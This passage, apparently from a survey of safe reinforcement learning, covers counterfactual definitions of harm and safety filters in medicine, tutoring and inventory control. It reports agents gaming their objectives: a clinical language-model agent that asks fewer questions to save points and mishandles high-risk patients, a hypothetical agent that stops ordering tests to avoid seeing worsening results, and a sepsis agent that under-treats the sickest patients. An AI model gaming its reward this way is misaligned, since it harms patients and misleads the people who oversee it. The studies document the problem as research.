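Richens and colleagues also prove a more general version of the two-hospital argument, for single decisions. They call an objective factual if it scores each case only by the circumstances, the action and the outcome. An ordinary reward is factual, and so is a penalty for entering a failure state. For any such objective, they construct two environments that share the same outcome probabilities for each action. Two of the actions are equally good on average, but one harms more people than the other in the first environment and fewer in the second. The objective gives the same scores in both environments, so in at least one of them it allows the agent to choose the more harmful action for no gain.

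The proof needs only mild assumptions, mainly that no action is so attractive in itself that its worst outcome beats the best outcome of another. It shows that troublesome environments exist, but not that an agent is likely to encounter one. A harm-averse agent cannot learn which environment it is in from the outcome statistics, because they are the same in both. It needs a causal model from another source, such as knowledge of how the allergy works.

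Without such a model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm. This is cautious but can remove the distinction that motivated the definition. The upper limit is min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent using it is again indifferent between them.

Penalising the spread of results does not solve this problem. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can add $10 to whatever the investment returns, or cancel the investment and recover $80. Adding $10 is always better than leaving the investment alone. But if the assistant subtracts 0.005 times the variance from the average, adding $10 scores 110 − 50 = 60 and cancelling scores 80. The assistant therefore cancels the investment to avoid fluctuations it did not cause.

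The main application is choosing a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, for patients with schizoaffective disorder. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to randomised trials, with no drug as the default. The dose with the largest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose slightly below that could reduce expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

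The 90% figure is less impressive in absolute terms. With the published parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, which is why λ has to be so large to change the dose. The result also depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which the trials could not observe. Still, near the dose with the best average outcome, a small reduction sacrifices almost none of the average improvement, so even a slight concern about harm can justify it.

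### Which comparison counts

The harm of a treatment changes with the default. For the gentle and the risky treatment, the same causal model gives these figures:

| Compared with | Harm of the gentle treatment | Harm of the risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.1 |
| The other treatment | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The gentle treatment is harmless compared with no treatment. But 20% of patients die with it, and 80% of those would have survived with the risky treatment, so 16% of all patients die avoidably when the two treatments are compared. Richens and colleagues let whoever is assessing harm choose the default to compare against. A drug regulator might choose a placebo, and a court might choose the treatment that the guidelines required.

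Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes the default can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the right baseline here is no treatment.

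Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Because of the default level, a failure to help does not count as harm. For example, a waiter who receives no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country without that expectation.

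Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion of cause than whether the outcome would have been different without the event. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball hits him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to be held as they actually were, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. With that fact fixed, he would have survived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

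Richens and colleagues answer with a case where the same method gives a strange result. An officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and another would have shot him if there had been one, so he would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him.

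A court assigning blame may want the definition that counts the heart attack as the cause of death. But preventing the heart attack would not have saved the man, and a hospital that wants fewer deaths needs to know whether a different action would have changed the result. The simpler comparison tests exactly this, so it is the right one for judging avoidability.

Even then, someone has to decide which actions were available. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. Its designers allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence without alerting the driver and causes a minor injury. The car helped compared with doing nothing, which would have caused a serious crash. The driver claims that he could have swerved around the vehicle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an available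 action, the injury was avoidable. Designers can make almost any outcome look unavoidable by leaving better options off the list of available actions, and the maximal safe set also depends on that list.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that simply summing expected harm across many people can lead to inappropriate answers.

### Detecting harm without counterfactuals

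Some statisticians doubt that detecting harm requires the counterfactual definition. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had defended it with a hypothetical treatment that lowers men's mortality by 28 percentage points in a randomised trial. When they added records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, a counterfactual analysis showed that 21% of the men would die if treated but survive if untreated.

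Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, found the same harm by comparing averages. The additional records let them separate men who would choose the treatment from men who would decline it. The treatment lowers mortality by 70 points in the first group and raises it by 70 points in the second. Since it lowers mortality by 28 points overall, the second group must make up 30% of the men, and the added deaths in that group equal 21% of all men (70% of 30%). This analysis is also more useful to a doctor, who can ask patients what they would choose.

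Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general if researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data. A counterfactual analysis can then establish that some harm occurred exactly when the treatment raises average mortality in some measurable group.

This weakens the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can reveal harm. It does not contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the two environments in the theorem differ in a part of the harm that outcome data cannot detect under either analysis. The two approaches agree on whether harm exists, but neither determines its size. In the example with the older and newer drugs, both establish that the older drug harms at least 10% of patients, but neither can rule out 20%. A doctor who accepts only measurable evidence should compare average results within the narrowest groups that the data support. Giving extra weight to individual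 harm requires an assumption about how a patient's two possible outcomes are related.

### A harm penalty in reinforcement learning

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) make that assumption explicit and build harm into the reward. In their introductory example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps. A higher score means a better result.

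| Policy | Total outcome | Share of decisions that harm the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery at both steps | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1/4 |

Choosing surgery counts as harmful if it gives the patient a worse result than medication would have at the same step. Surgery at the second step harms two of the four patients but raises the total by one point, so an agent that maximises the total chooses it.

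To change this, Li and colleagues replace the outcome Y of each step by

R = Y − β × HR(s, a)

where HR(s, a) is the *harm rate*, the share of patients in state s who do worse with action a than with a reference action. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, surgery at the second step gains an average of 0.25 points per patient and has a harm rate of 1/2, so the agent switches to medication if β is greater than 0.5.

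The method estimates the harm rate from past data, subtracts the penalty from each recorded outcome and then applies an ordinary learning algorithm to the adjusted data. To estimate the harm rate, the main version assumes that a patient's outcomes under the two actions follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. If m and m′ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference action, σ and σ′ their standard deviations and ρ the correlation between them,

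HR = Φ( (m′ − m) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Past data can provide the averages and standard deviations. They cannot provide ρ, because no patient receives both actions at the same step. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose surgery is one point better on average and both standard deviations are 2:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
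| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

With ρ = 1, every patient gains exactly one point from surgery. With ρ = 0, a patient's outcome with surgery is unrelated to what it would be with medication, so surgery leaves many patients worse off. The same records fit both values of ρ. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusions hold.

The data covered 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly measurements. The agent chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. The ranges cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

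| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Penalty β = 3 | 5.317–5.701 | 12.2–13.0% |
| Penalty β = 5 | 5.085–5.246 | 8.1–11.3% |
| Penalty β = 7 | 4.901–5.095 | 6.5–7.7% |
| Random choice | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Historical frequencies | 3.345 | 38.3% |

In the most favourable case, the penalty halved the harm rate and reduced the outcome by 6%. The strongest penalty reduced the harm rate by at least 71% and the outcome by 16% to 19%. Designers can adjust this trade-off with a single number.

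The harm rates deserve less confidence because nobody observed harm directly. They come from the same kind of formula as the penalty, so a wrong assumption would affect both. The estimates for the three policies without a penalty are identical at all three values of the correlation ρ, although the formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ. This suggests that the test varied ρ only in training. If so, it does not show how uncertain the harm rates are. The last row does not fairly represent past treatment, since it uses only how often doctors chose each combination and ignores how they matched drugs to patients.

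The definition also compares outcomes at only a single step. A drug that makes a patient feel worse this month but prevents a relapse next year therefore counts as harmful, while one with the opposite effects counts as harmless. The learning algorithm takes later outcomes and penalties into account, but each penalty measures only immediate harm.

Designers can plan for the worst possible correlation instead of guessing it. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* studies how to change a baseline policy to improve average welfare while keeping the worst-case individual harm below a limit. Under certain conditions, the best plan ranks groups of patients by a priority score and moves each selected group directly to the treatment with the best average result for that group. In a reanalysis of I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that tests several treatments, accounting for harm could change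 which treatments looked less promising for which patients.

A limit on worst-case harm can reduce the number of lives saved. Moving every patient from the older drug to the newer one would save 10 lives in 100, but in the worst case it would also kill 10 patients in 100 who would have survived with the older drug. If the limit is 5%, the hospital can switch at most half of its patients, which saves only 5 lives in 100.

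## Healthcare and education

Intensive care meets almost none of the five conditions that make safe regions work for robots. Teaching most clearly fails to meet the fifth, because a poor lesson can do all its harm without putting the student in a forbidden state. Safe regions do suit some medical tasks, mainly those in which an agent controls one quantity that a sensor measures continuously, such as blood glucose.

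### Patients who start outside the region

A vehicle can start each episode at a safe distance from the wall, but patients entering intensive care are already seriously ill or injured. If designers define the safe region by normal blood pressure and working organs, many patients start outside it, and some cannot return to it under any treatment. A safety filter does little for patients who start outside the region, because its guarantee covers only systems that start inside.

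Death is a clear failure state, but it is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. *medR* (2026) notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment, while a severely ill one may die despite the best care. An agent that learns only from whether patients survived therefore has trouble distinguishing good treatment from luck.

Earlier warning signs are harder to use as the boundary of a safe region because safe limits differ between people. A blood pressure that suits a healthy young adult may be too low for someone whose organs have adapted to years of high blood pressure. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each patient.

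The recorded state also leaves a lot out, and the agent can affect what it contains. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that chooses which tests to order as well as which treatments to give. It might stop ordering blood tests to avoid seeing evidence of a worsening infection. A safe region defined by test results has the same problem, because the records won't show a patient leaving it if nobody runs the tests.

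Withholding treatment can be dangerous, unlike cutting the power to a robot arm, and past records may not show how dangerous it is. Riachi and colleagues describe an agent trained on records of patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The designers penalised high scores for organ failure, and the agent ended up recommending less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, those patients had bad scores despite aggressive treatment. The agent could not learn that they would have done worse without treatment, because the records contained no such cases. Engineers can fill a gap like this for a robot by letting it fall over in a simulator, but doctors can't leave patients with severe sepsis untreated to collect the missing data.

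A patient can come to harm even while staying within a sensible range. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used records of 47,144 stays to train policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives. Policies that only minimised pain chose actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge, while policies that also optimised for survival were associated with lower mortality. The effects were modest, and associations in records do not prove that the drugs caused the deaths. But a patient can stay free of pain and still die from the treatment that relieved it, and a limit on pain would not detect that harm.

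### Medical dead ends

The nearest medical counterpart of a safe region comes from Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They argued that past treatment records are too limited to show which policy is best but may be enough to show which treatments to avoid. A medical dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next.

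Their method learns two value functions. The first, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The second, Q_R, uses a reward of 1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards, so both have a direct interpretation:

−Q_D(s, a) = the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s

Q_R(s, a) = the highest achievable probability of recovery after treatment a in state s

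"Achievable" means doctors choose the best treatment at every later step. If Q_D is −0.3, at least 30% of such patients die even with ideal care from then on. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, Q_R = 1 + Q_D, so the two functions contain the same information. Fatemi and colleagues estimated them with separate neural networks so that they could use the second to confirm the first's results.

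In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. In a *rescue state*, some course of treatment is certain to end in recovery. Rescue states correspond to the maximal safe set. The vehicle is always in one of these two conditions, but most patients with sepsis are in between, with a chance of recovery that treatment can raise or lower, so the method produces graded warnings.

The gradation also appears in the rule for choosing treatments. If π(s, a) is the probability that a policy chooses treatment a in state s, the rule is

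π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment's minimum risk of death is 80%, a policy may therefore choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy following this rule avoids each treatment at least in proportion to its chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death.

Taken literally, the rule can forbid a doctor from always giving the better treatment. If a patient's two possible treatments have minimum risks of 30% and 40%, the rule limits the probability of choosing them to 70% and 60% respectively. In a dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no choice obeys the rule. The rule comes from research on exploration, where an agent has to try many actions anyway. A doctor needs to compare the treatments, and can use the same Q_D values to do so.

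### What the sepsis records revealed

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis from a public database of intensive-care records, of whom 1,881 died. They averaged each of 44 measurements over four-hour periods, and a neural network summarised each patient's history as a state. Treatment was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for a separate 20%, which included 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

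The researchers used two warning levels, with a red flag at thresholds of −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R, and a yellow flag at −0.15 and 0.85. A red flag therefore starts at an estimated 25% risk of death, far below the certainty that defines a dead end. They chose the thresholds to keep both false alarms and missed cases low. To flag a patient's state rather than a single treatment, they took the median value over all 25 treatments.

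| Result at the red threshold | Patients who died | False alarms or survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged 24 hours before death | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients identified as in a dead end up to 48 hours before death | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Patients who kept a red flag for more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The last row corresponds to roughly 92 patients who died and 13 who survived. A long-lasting red flag is therefore a serious warning, but about one in eight patients who had one were not in a dead end. The method also recognized many deaths only late. Only 5% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours, and 13.9% had one throughout their last eight.

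The researchers then looked at 151 patients whose records covered at least 24 hours before their first flag of either colour and 16 hours after it. Of these, 77 survived. The patients who survived and those who died had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before the flag, but diverged afterwards. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, at the same time as doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply. The treatments patients received also had worse estimated values than the best fifth of those available.

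Fatemi and colleagues suggest that some treatments may have pushed patients towards dead ends. The records also fit another explanation, since doctors give more of these treatments when they see a patient getting worse. If the doctors noticed something that the 44 measurements missed, a necessary treatment would look like the cause of the decline. The researchers leave the causal question to future work.

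The definition of death creates a related difficulty. The study counted as death the last recorded point before an expected death, which in some cases was when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually stop treating patients who look beyond help, the records will link their condition to death, whether or not further treatment could have saved some of them. A filter that excluded flagged patients from treatment would then make its own predictions come true. Fatemi and colleagues warn against this use and say that nobody should read even a red flag as a precise dead end or as a decision about whether to treat.

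The study had no data from a second hospital, and no clinicians reviewed the treatments it advised against. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the method to give earlier warnings. The extended version estimates the whole range of possible outcomes and judges a state by the worst of them, because an average can hide a treatment's danger. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists the original method among those that researchers have evaluated only on past records.

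### Blood glucose has a target range

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or use a pump. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), which *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also takes as the normal range. Too little glucose can quickly cause unconsciousness, while too much does most of its damage over years. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes.

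Insulin works with a delay, so the amount still active plays the same role as the vehicle's speed. A dose already injected keeps lowering glucose after the agent stops giving more, and several small doses can together cause a dangerous drop. A person at 90 mg/dL may be safe or may be on the way to 50, depending on how much insulin is still active. A useful safe region has to account for both active insulin and current glucose.

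In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained eight existing algorithms, each on one simulated patient per group, and tested them on nine others. The groups covered three age ranges and three forms of diabetes treatment. Seven of the algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time, but only 74% to 78% of the time with the new patients. The eighth performed badly with both.

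To protect the new patients, the researchers added a safety filter that predicts glucose for each likely combination of dose and meal. Its predictor adapts to the individual by combining several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted according to that person's recent data. What the filter does depends on the current reading:

| Current glucose | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Blocks insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrate |
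| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Leaves the choice to the agent |
| 80 mg/dL or more | Penalises actions predicted to take glucose too low or too high |

The lower limit for predicted glucose is 80 mg/dL, which leaves a 10 mg/dL margin for error above the actual limit of 70. If the predictor overestimates glucose by at most 10 mg/dL with probability 1 − α, any action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the prediction period with at least that probability. In tests on simulated data, the average error over two hours was about 2.8 mg/dL.

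The filter makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out, so this guarantee is weaker than it looks. It also turns off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small sensor errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The agent therefore acts without those predictions just above the lower limit, where a robot's filter would be most active.

The results were good all the same. The table shows the percentage of time in range for two of the algorithms, both of which limit an expected total cost during training:

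| Simulated patients | CPO alone | CPO with filter | PPO-Lag alone | PPO-Lag with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 80.8 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 85.6 |
| Type 2, with pump | 81.5 | 95.1 | 78.8 | 93.0 |
| Type 2, without pump | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 81.8 |

A simpler filter with fixed thresholds had a target range but no model of insulin's later effects, and it often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose with large doses of insulin, which caused low glucose. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again.

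Glucose control clearly meets the first condition, since a sensor can detect the harm. The second holds for the target range, which is much the same for most patients, although their responses to insulin differ. The third holds fairly well because the agent can act in both directions. It can recommend carbohydrate when glucose is too low, and it can pause insulin, as the controller in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* did for a simulated adolescent one evening. But the patient has to eat the carbohydrate, and a long pause in insulin is itself dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes.

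The fourth condition is the weakest. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress can invalidate the predictions. The fifth holds only in part, because large glucose swings can do harm even within the range. With PPO-Lag, the filter increased time in range for patients without a pump but also made their glucose more variable.

Patients' glucose also leaves the safe range far more often than a robot could be allowed to hit people. A patient whose glucose is in range 95% of the time still spends over an hour a day outside it. This is acceptable because a brief, mild excursion is reversible, so researchers report the average time outside the range and do not require glucose to stay within it at all times.

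The time patients spend with blood glucose too low matters most. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses a filter that reduces a risky insulin dose to the largest one it predicts to be safe. The simulated adults were in range 83.75% of the time but below 70 mg/dL for 8.83%, or about two hours a day. With a conventional controller, they were below 70 mg/dL for over five hours a day.

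Real patients have done much better on this measure with automated insulin delivery. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used an app that controlled their insulin without meal information. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% under conventional treatment, and below 70 mg/dL only 0.1% of the time. The comparison with the simulations is loose, since type 2 diabetes carries a lower risk of low glucose. But it shows that time in range alone is a poor measure of safety, because a controller can raise it while causing more dangerous lows.

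### Blood pressure and ventilation

Controlling blood pressure under anaesthesia has similar advantages. Monitors measure it continuously or every few minutes, vasopressors act quickly, and an anaesthetist is there to take over. Randomised trials have tested controllers that automatically adjust the vasopressor norepinephrine during abdominal surgery and after heart surgery. The limits still have to suit the patient, but staff can set them before the operation and keep them throughout, much as engineers choose one region for a walking robot and another for a crawling one.

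Ventilation also has measurable limits, such as those on blood oxygen and lung pressure, and its effects appear within minutes. An agent that learns from old records can lose this advantage. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* lists one well-known agent for ventilator settings that learned from data grouped into four-hour intervals. A patient's oxygen can fall dangerously and recover many times in four hours, so checking the safe region only at those intervals would miss most of the danger it was meant to prevent.

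### Agents that question patients

Language models that interview patients pose a different problem, because their worst mistake may be failing to ask a question. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated woman whose lips have been swelling since the night before. She says that she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if asked directly. Some blood pressure drugs can cause dangerous swelling, so an agent that doesn't ask which one she takes may send her home with the wrong advice without having said anything forbidden.

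Liévin and colleagues, at Google, trained an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations of up to 60 messages. Some of the simulated patients hid information or resisted advice. A second model scored each consultation on qualities such as diagnostic accuracy, management of the illness and communication, and subtracted points for serious safety errors. With difficult patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and the rate of missed red flags (symptoms that suggest a dangerous illness) fell by 31%. Clinicians who did not know which agent was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. All these consultations were simulated, so the improvement has yet to be confirmed with real patients.

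This kind of scoring is based on what a competent doctor would have found out, so it penalises avoidable errors more directly than a safe region could. It still depends on scoring the right things. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, examined what happens when designers reward only the outcome. Their agent, a small medical language model, could ask about up to 18 findings in a simulated patient with chest or abdominal pain before choosing what to do. Each question deducted 0.03 points, and the final choice earned points for how well it suited the patient's hidden condition. A choice worth 0.90 after three questions therefore scored 0.81.

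Murphy and Saenz built the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions and decisions, which averages about 3.9 questions. They could then measure exactly how far the agent fell short of it, which is impossible with a real patient.

| Training | Average score, all 60 test cases | Average score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
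| Outcomes only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Outcomes, plus credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

Training on outcomes alone raised the average result but worsened results for high-risk patients. The agent had learned to save points by asking fewer questions. For one patient who needed emergency treatment, the best policy asks four questions and scores 0.83. The trained agent usually asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment and scored 0.17.

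Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the decline could reflect the details of those two simulated patients. In a second task, deciding whether to renew a prescription, outcome training raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut the high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032. This gives the finding some support, although it comes from a single training run with seven high-risk cases. In a third task, choosing a dose of a blood thinner, the score for patients at high risk of clots rose, but this was because the agent treated aggressively after asking hardly any questions, which happened to suit those patients.

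Designers could require the agent to ask certain questions before making any decision. This is a rule about order, so it can be expressed as a region once memory is added. It would work well for a known checklist, but an agent can satisfy it by asking about everything, and asking too many questions is also a problem. Murphy and Saenz trained questioning and deciding separately in another version of the experiment. At its best, the agent handled both high-risk cases well, but it asked 4.4 questions on average and almost never came close to the best possible result for patients with nothing seriously wrong.

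### A wasted lesson leaves no mark

A student who sits through a useless lesson misses what a better lesson would have taught. The student knows as much afterwards as before, so there is no collision to detect and no state that the tutor should have avoided. Two students may both score 65 on a test even though one was taught well and the other could have reached 80 with better lessons.

Schools record some events that resemble failure states, such as dropping out, but a student can finish a course and still learn very little. A tutor also cannot stop safely, because a break takes up time the student could have spent learning, and the student may forget some of what they knew.

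A tutor also cannot observe what a student knows. It has to estimate this from answers, which may be lucky guesses or careless slips. If its model leaves something out, the estimate can look good while the teaching is poor. In one simulation with a model that ignored forgetting, a learning agent brought students to apparent mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37. It relied heavily on quizzes, contrary to what researchers know about lasting learning. Real students might have forgotten much of the material a month later.

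One common teaching rule resembles a safe region. Many tutoring programs estimate the probability that a student has mastered a skill and move on only when it exceeds 95%. A filter could enforce this by blocking the next topic until then. The rule prevents students from moving on too early, but a student could still spend weeks on exercises that teach nothing, because staying on the same topic never breaks the rule.

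### What sequencing experiments have found

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to choose exercises for students since the 1960s. A review of experiments up to the end of 2018 found about 40 that compared a learned sequence with at least one alternative. In 21 of them, a learned sequence did significantly better than every alternative tested. Four showed a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten showed no significant difference, and in one an alternative did better.

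These results are less encouraging than they look because many of the experiments used weak comparisons. Of the experiments that found a benefit, 71% compared against only random sequences or other learned sequences with no record of success, versus 35% of those that found no benefit. A sequence that beats a random order may still teach students less than a good teacher's plan would.

Results also depended heavily on the type of material. Learned sequences did better in 11 of 14 experiments on separate facts, such as foreign vocabulary, where psychologists have good models of how people forget. They had no clear success with topics that build on one another, such as fractions, where nobody has an equally good model. The fourth condition matters here too, because when the dynamics are poorly understood, a tutor's simulations can predict gains that students never see. Simulations had predicted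 such gains before several of the unsuccessful experiments.

A recent trial dealt with harder material and used a more realistic comparison. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot to help them. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, as is common, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

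The algorithm estimated each student's initial performance, learning speed, and the highest level the student could reach by solving every problem. It updated these estimates from the student's serious attempts at each problem and the quality of the conversation with the chatbot. Before each problem, it simulated many possible sequences and chose the first step of the best one. The third estimate is a guess at what the student could have achieved, and a safe region includes no comparison with that level.

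At the end, the students took a written exam without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true benefit may be very small or nearly twice as large. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but this conversion relies on estimates from other subjects and countries.

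Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. These differences appear to account for most of the gain, though the researchers caution that this part of the analysis may not be causal. The students with the fixed order followed an ordinary course and did the required work, and nothing went visibly wrong. The only evidence that they could have learned more is the other group's exam results.

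Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations on average, while students with previous experience gained 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. As with the older and newer drugs, the near-zero average could include some students who learned more and others who learned less.

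## Inventory control and advertising bids

Running out of stock is a poor choice of failure state for an agent that decides how much to order, because even the best possible policy runs out regularly. Stockouts do lose sales and annoy customers, and they are easier to detect than wasted lessons because a shop's records show exactly when a shelf was empty.

### How much to order

Suppose a shop places one order per period, before it knows the demand D. Each unit of demand it can't meet costs b, mainly in lost profit, and each unit left over costs h, for storage or waste. If the shop already plans to order q units, one more unit saves b when demand exceeds q and costs h when it does not. The extra unit is therefore worth ordering as long as

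b × P( D > q ) > h × P( D ≤ q )

As q grows, the left side falls and the right side rises. The best order q* is the point where they are equal:

P( D ≤ q* ) = b / ( b + h )

This is the *newsvendor rule*, named after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. The shop should order enough stock that the chance of meeting all demand equals the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs. If surplus stock costs anything, that chance is below 1, so the best policy allows some shortages.

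Suppose a missing unit costs 9 and a surplus unit costs 1, the ratio *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses in its synthetic tests. The best order then meets all demand in 90% of periods. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that order is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126.

| Order | Periods with a shortage | Average unmet demand | Average surplus | Expected cost |
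|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 126 | 10% | 0.9 | 26.6 | 35 |
| 147 | 1% | 0.07 | 46.6 | 47 |
| 162 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 61.8 | 62 |

Limiting shortages to 1 period in 1,000 raises the expected cost by about three quarters. An order of 162 would minimize expected cost only if a missing unit cost 999 times as much as a surplus one, which may be true of an antidote in a hospital pharmacy but isn't true of milk.

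If demand has no upper limit, no shop can guarantee that it will never run out. The procedure for computing the maximal safe set would assume worst-case demand and discard every state, because no order is large enough. Designers could assume that demand never exceeds 200 units, but the shop would then have to order 200 units every period, at an expected cost of about 100.

A shortage is not evidence that the shop made a mistake. If the shop orders 126 units and customers want 140, a larger order would have prevented the shortage, but 126 was still the right order given what the shop knew at the time.

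### Limits that a warehouse can keep

A safe region works well for limiting excess stock. Suppose a warehouse has room for 500 units, with 300 on the shelves and 150 on the way. The agent can order at most 50 more, because all the present stock may still be there when the deliveries arrive. A filter that counted only the stock on the shelves would allow an order of 200, which might not fit. Counting the stock on the way makes the region closed, because the agent can always stay inside it by ordering nothing.

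A cash limit works similarly if the state includes the bills that will fall due. For food, the state must include the age of each batch so the filter can block the sale of anything past its date. Throwing a batch away is always possible, though it costs money. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) trains agents at Amazon for perishable goods and for joint decisions on what to buy and what to remove.

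An agent that never orders anything eventually obeys all these limits and has nothing to sell. To prevent that, companies set targets for shortages.

### Service levels

A *service level* is a target for how reliably a company meets demand. The company can define it as the share of periods without a shortage or as the share of demand it meets from stock. With an order of 126, the shop scores 90% on the first measure and 99% on the second, because most of its shortages are small.

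Both measures are averages over many periods, so a safe region cannot express them for a single period. Designers could replace the target with a quota, such as at most three shortages in 30 days, and add the number of shortages still allowed to the state. But after the third shortage, the filter would have to rule out a fourth, and no order can guarantee that.

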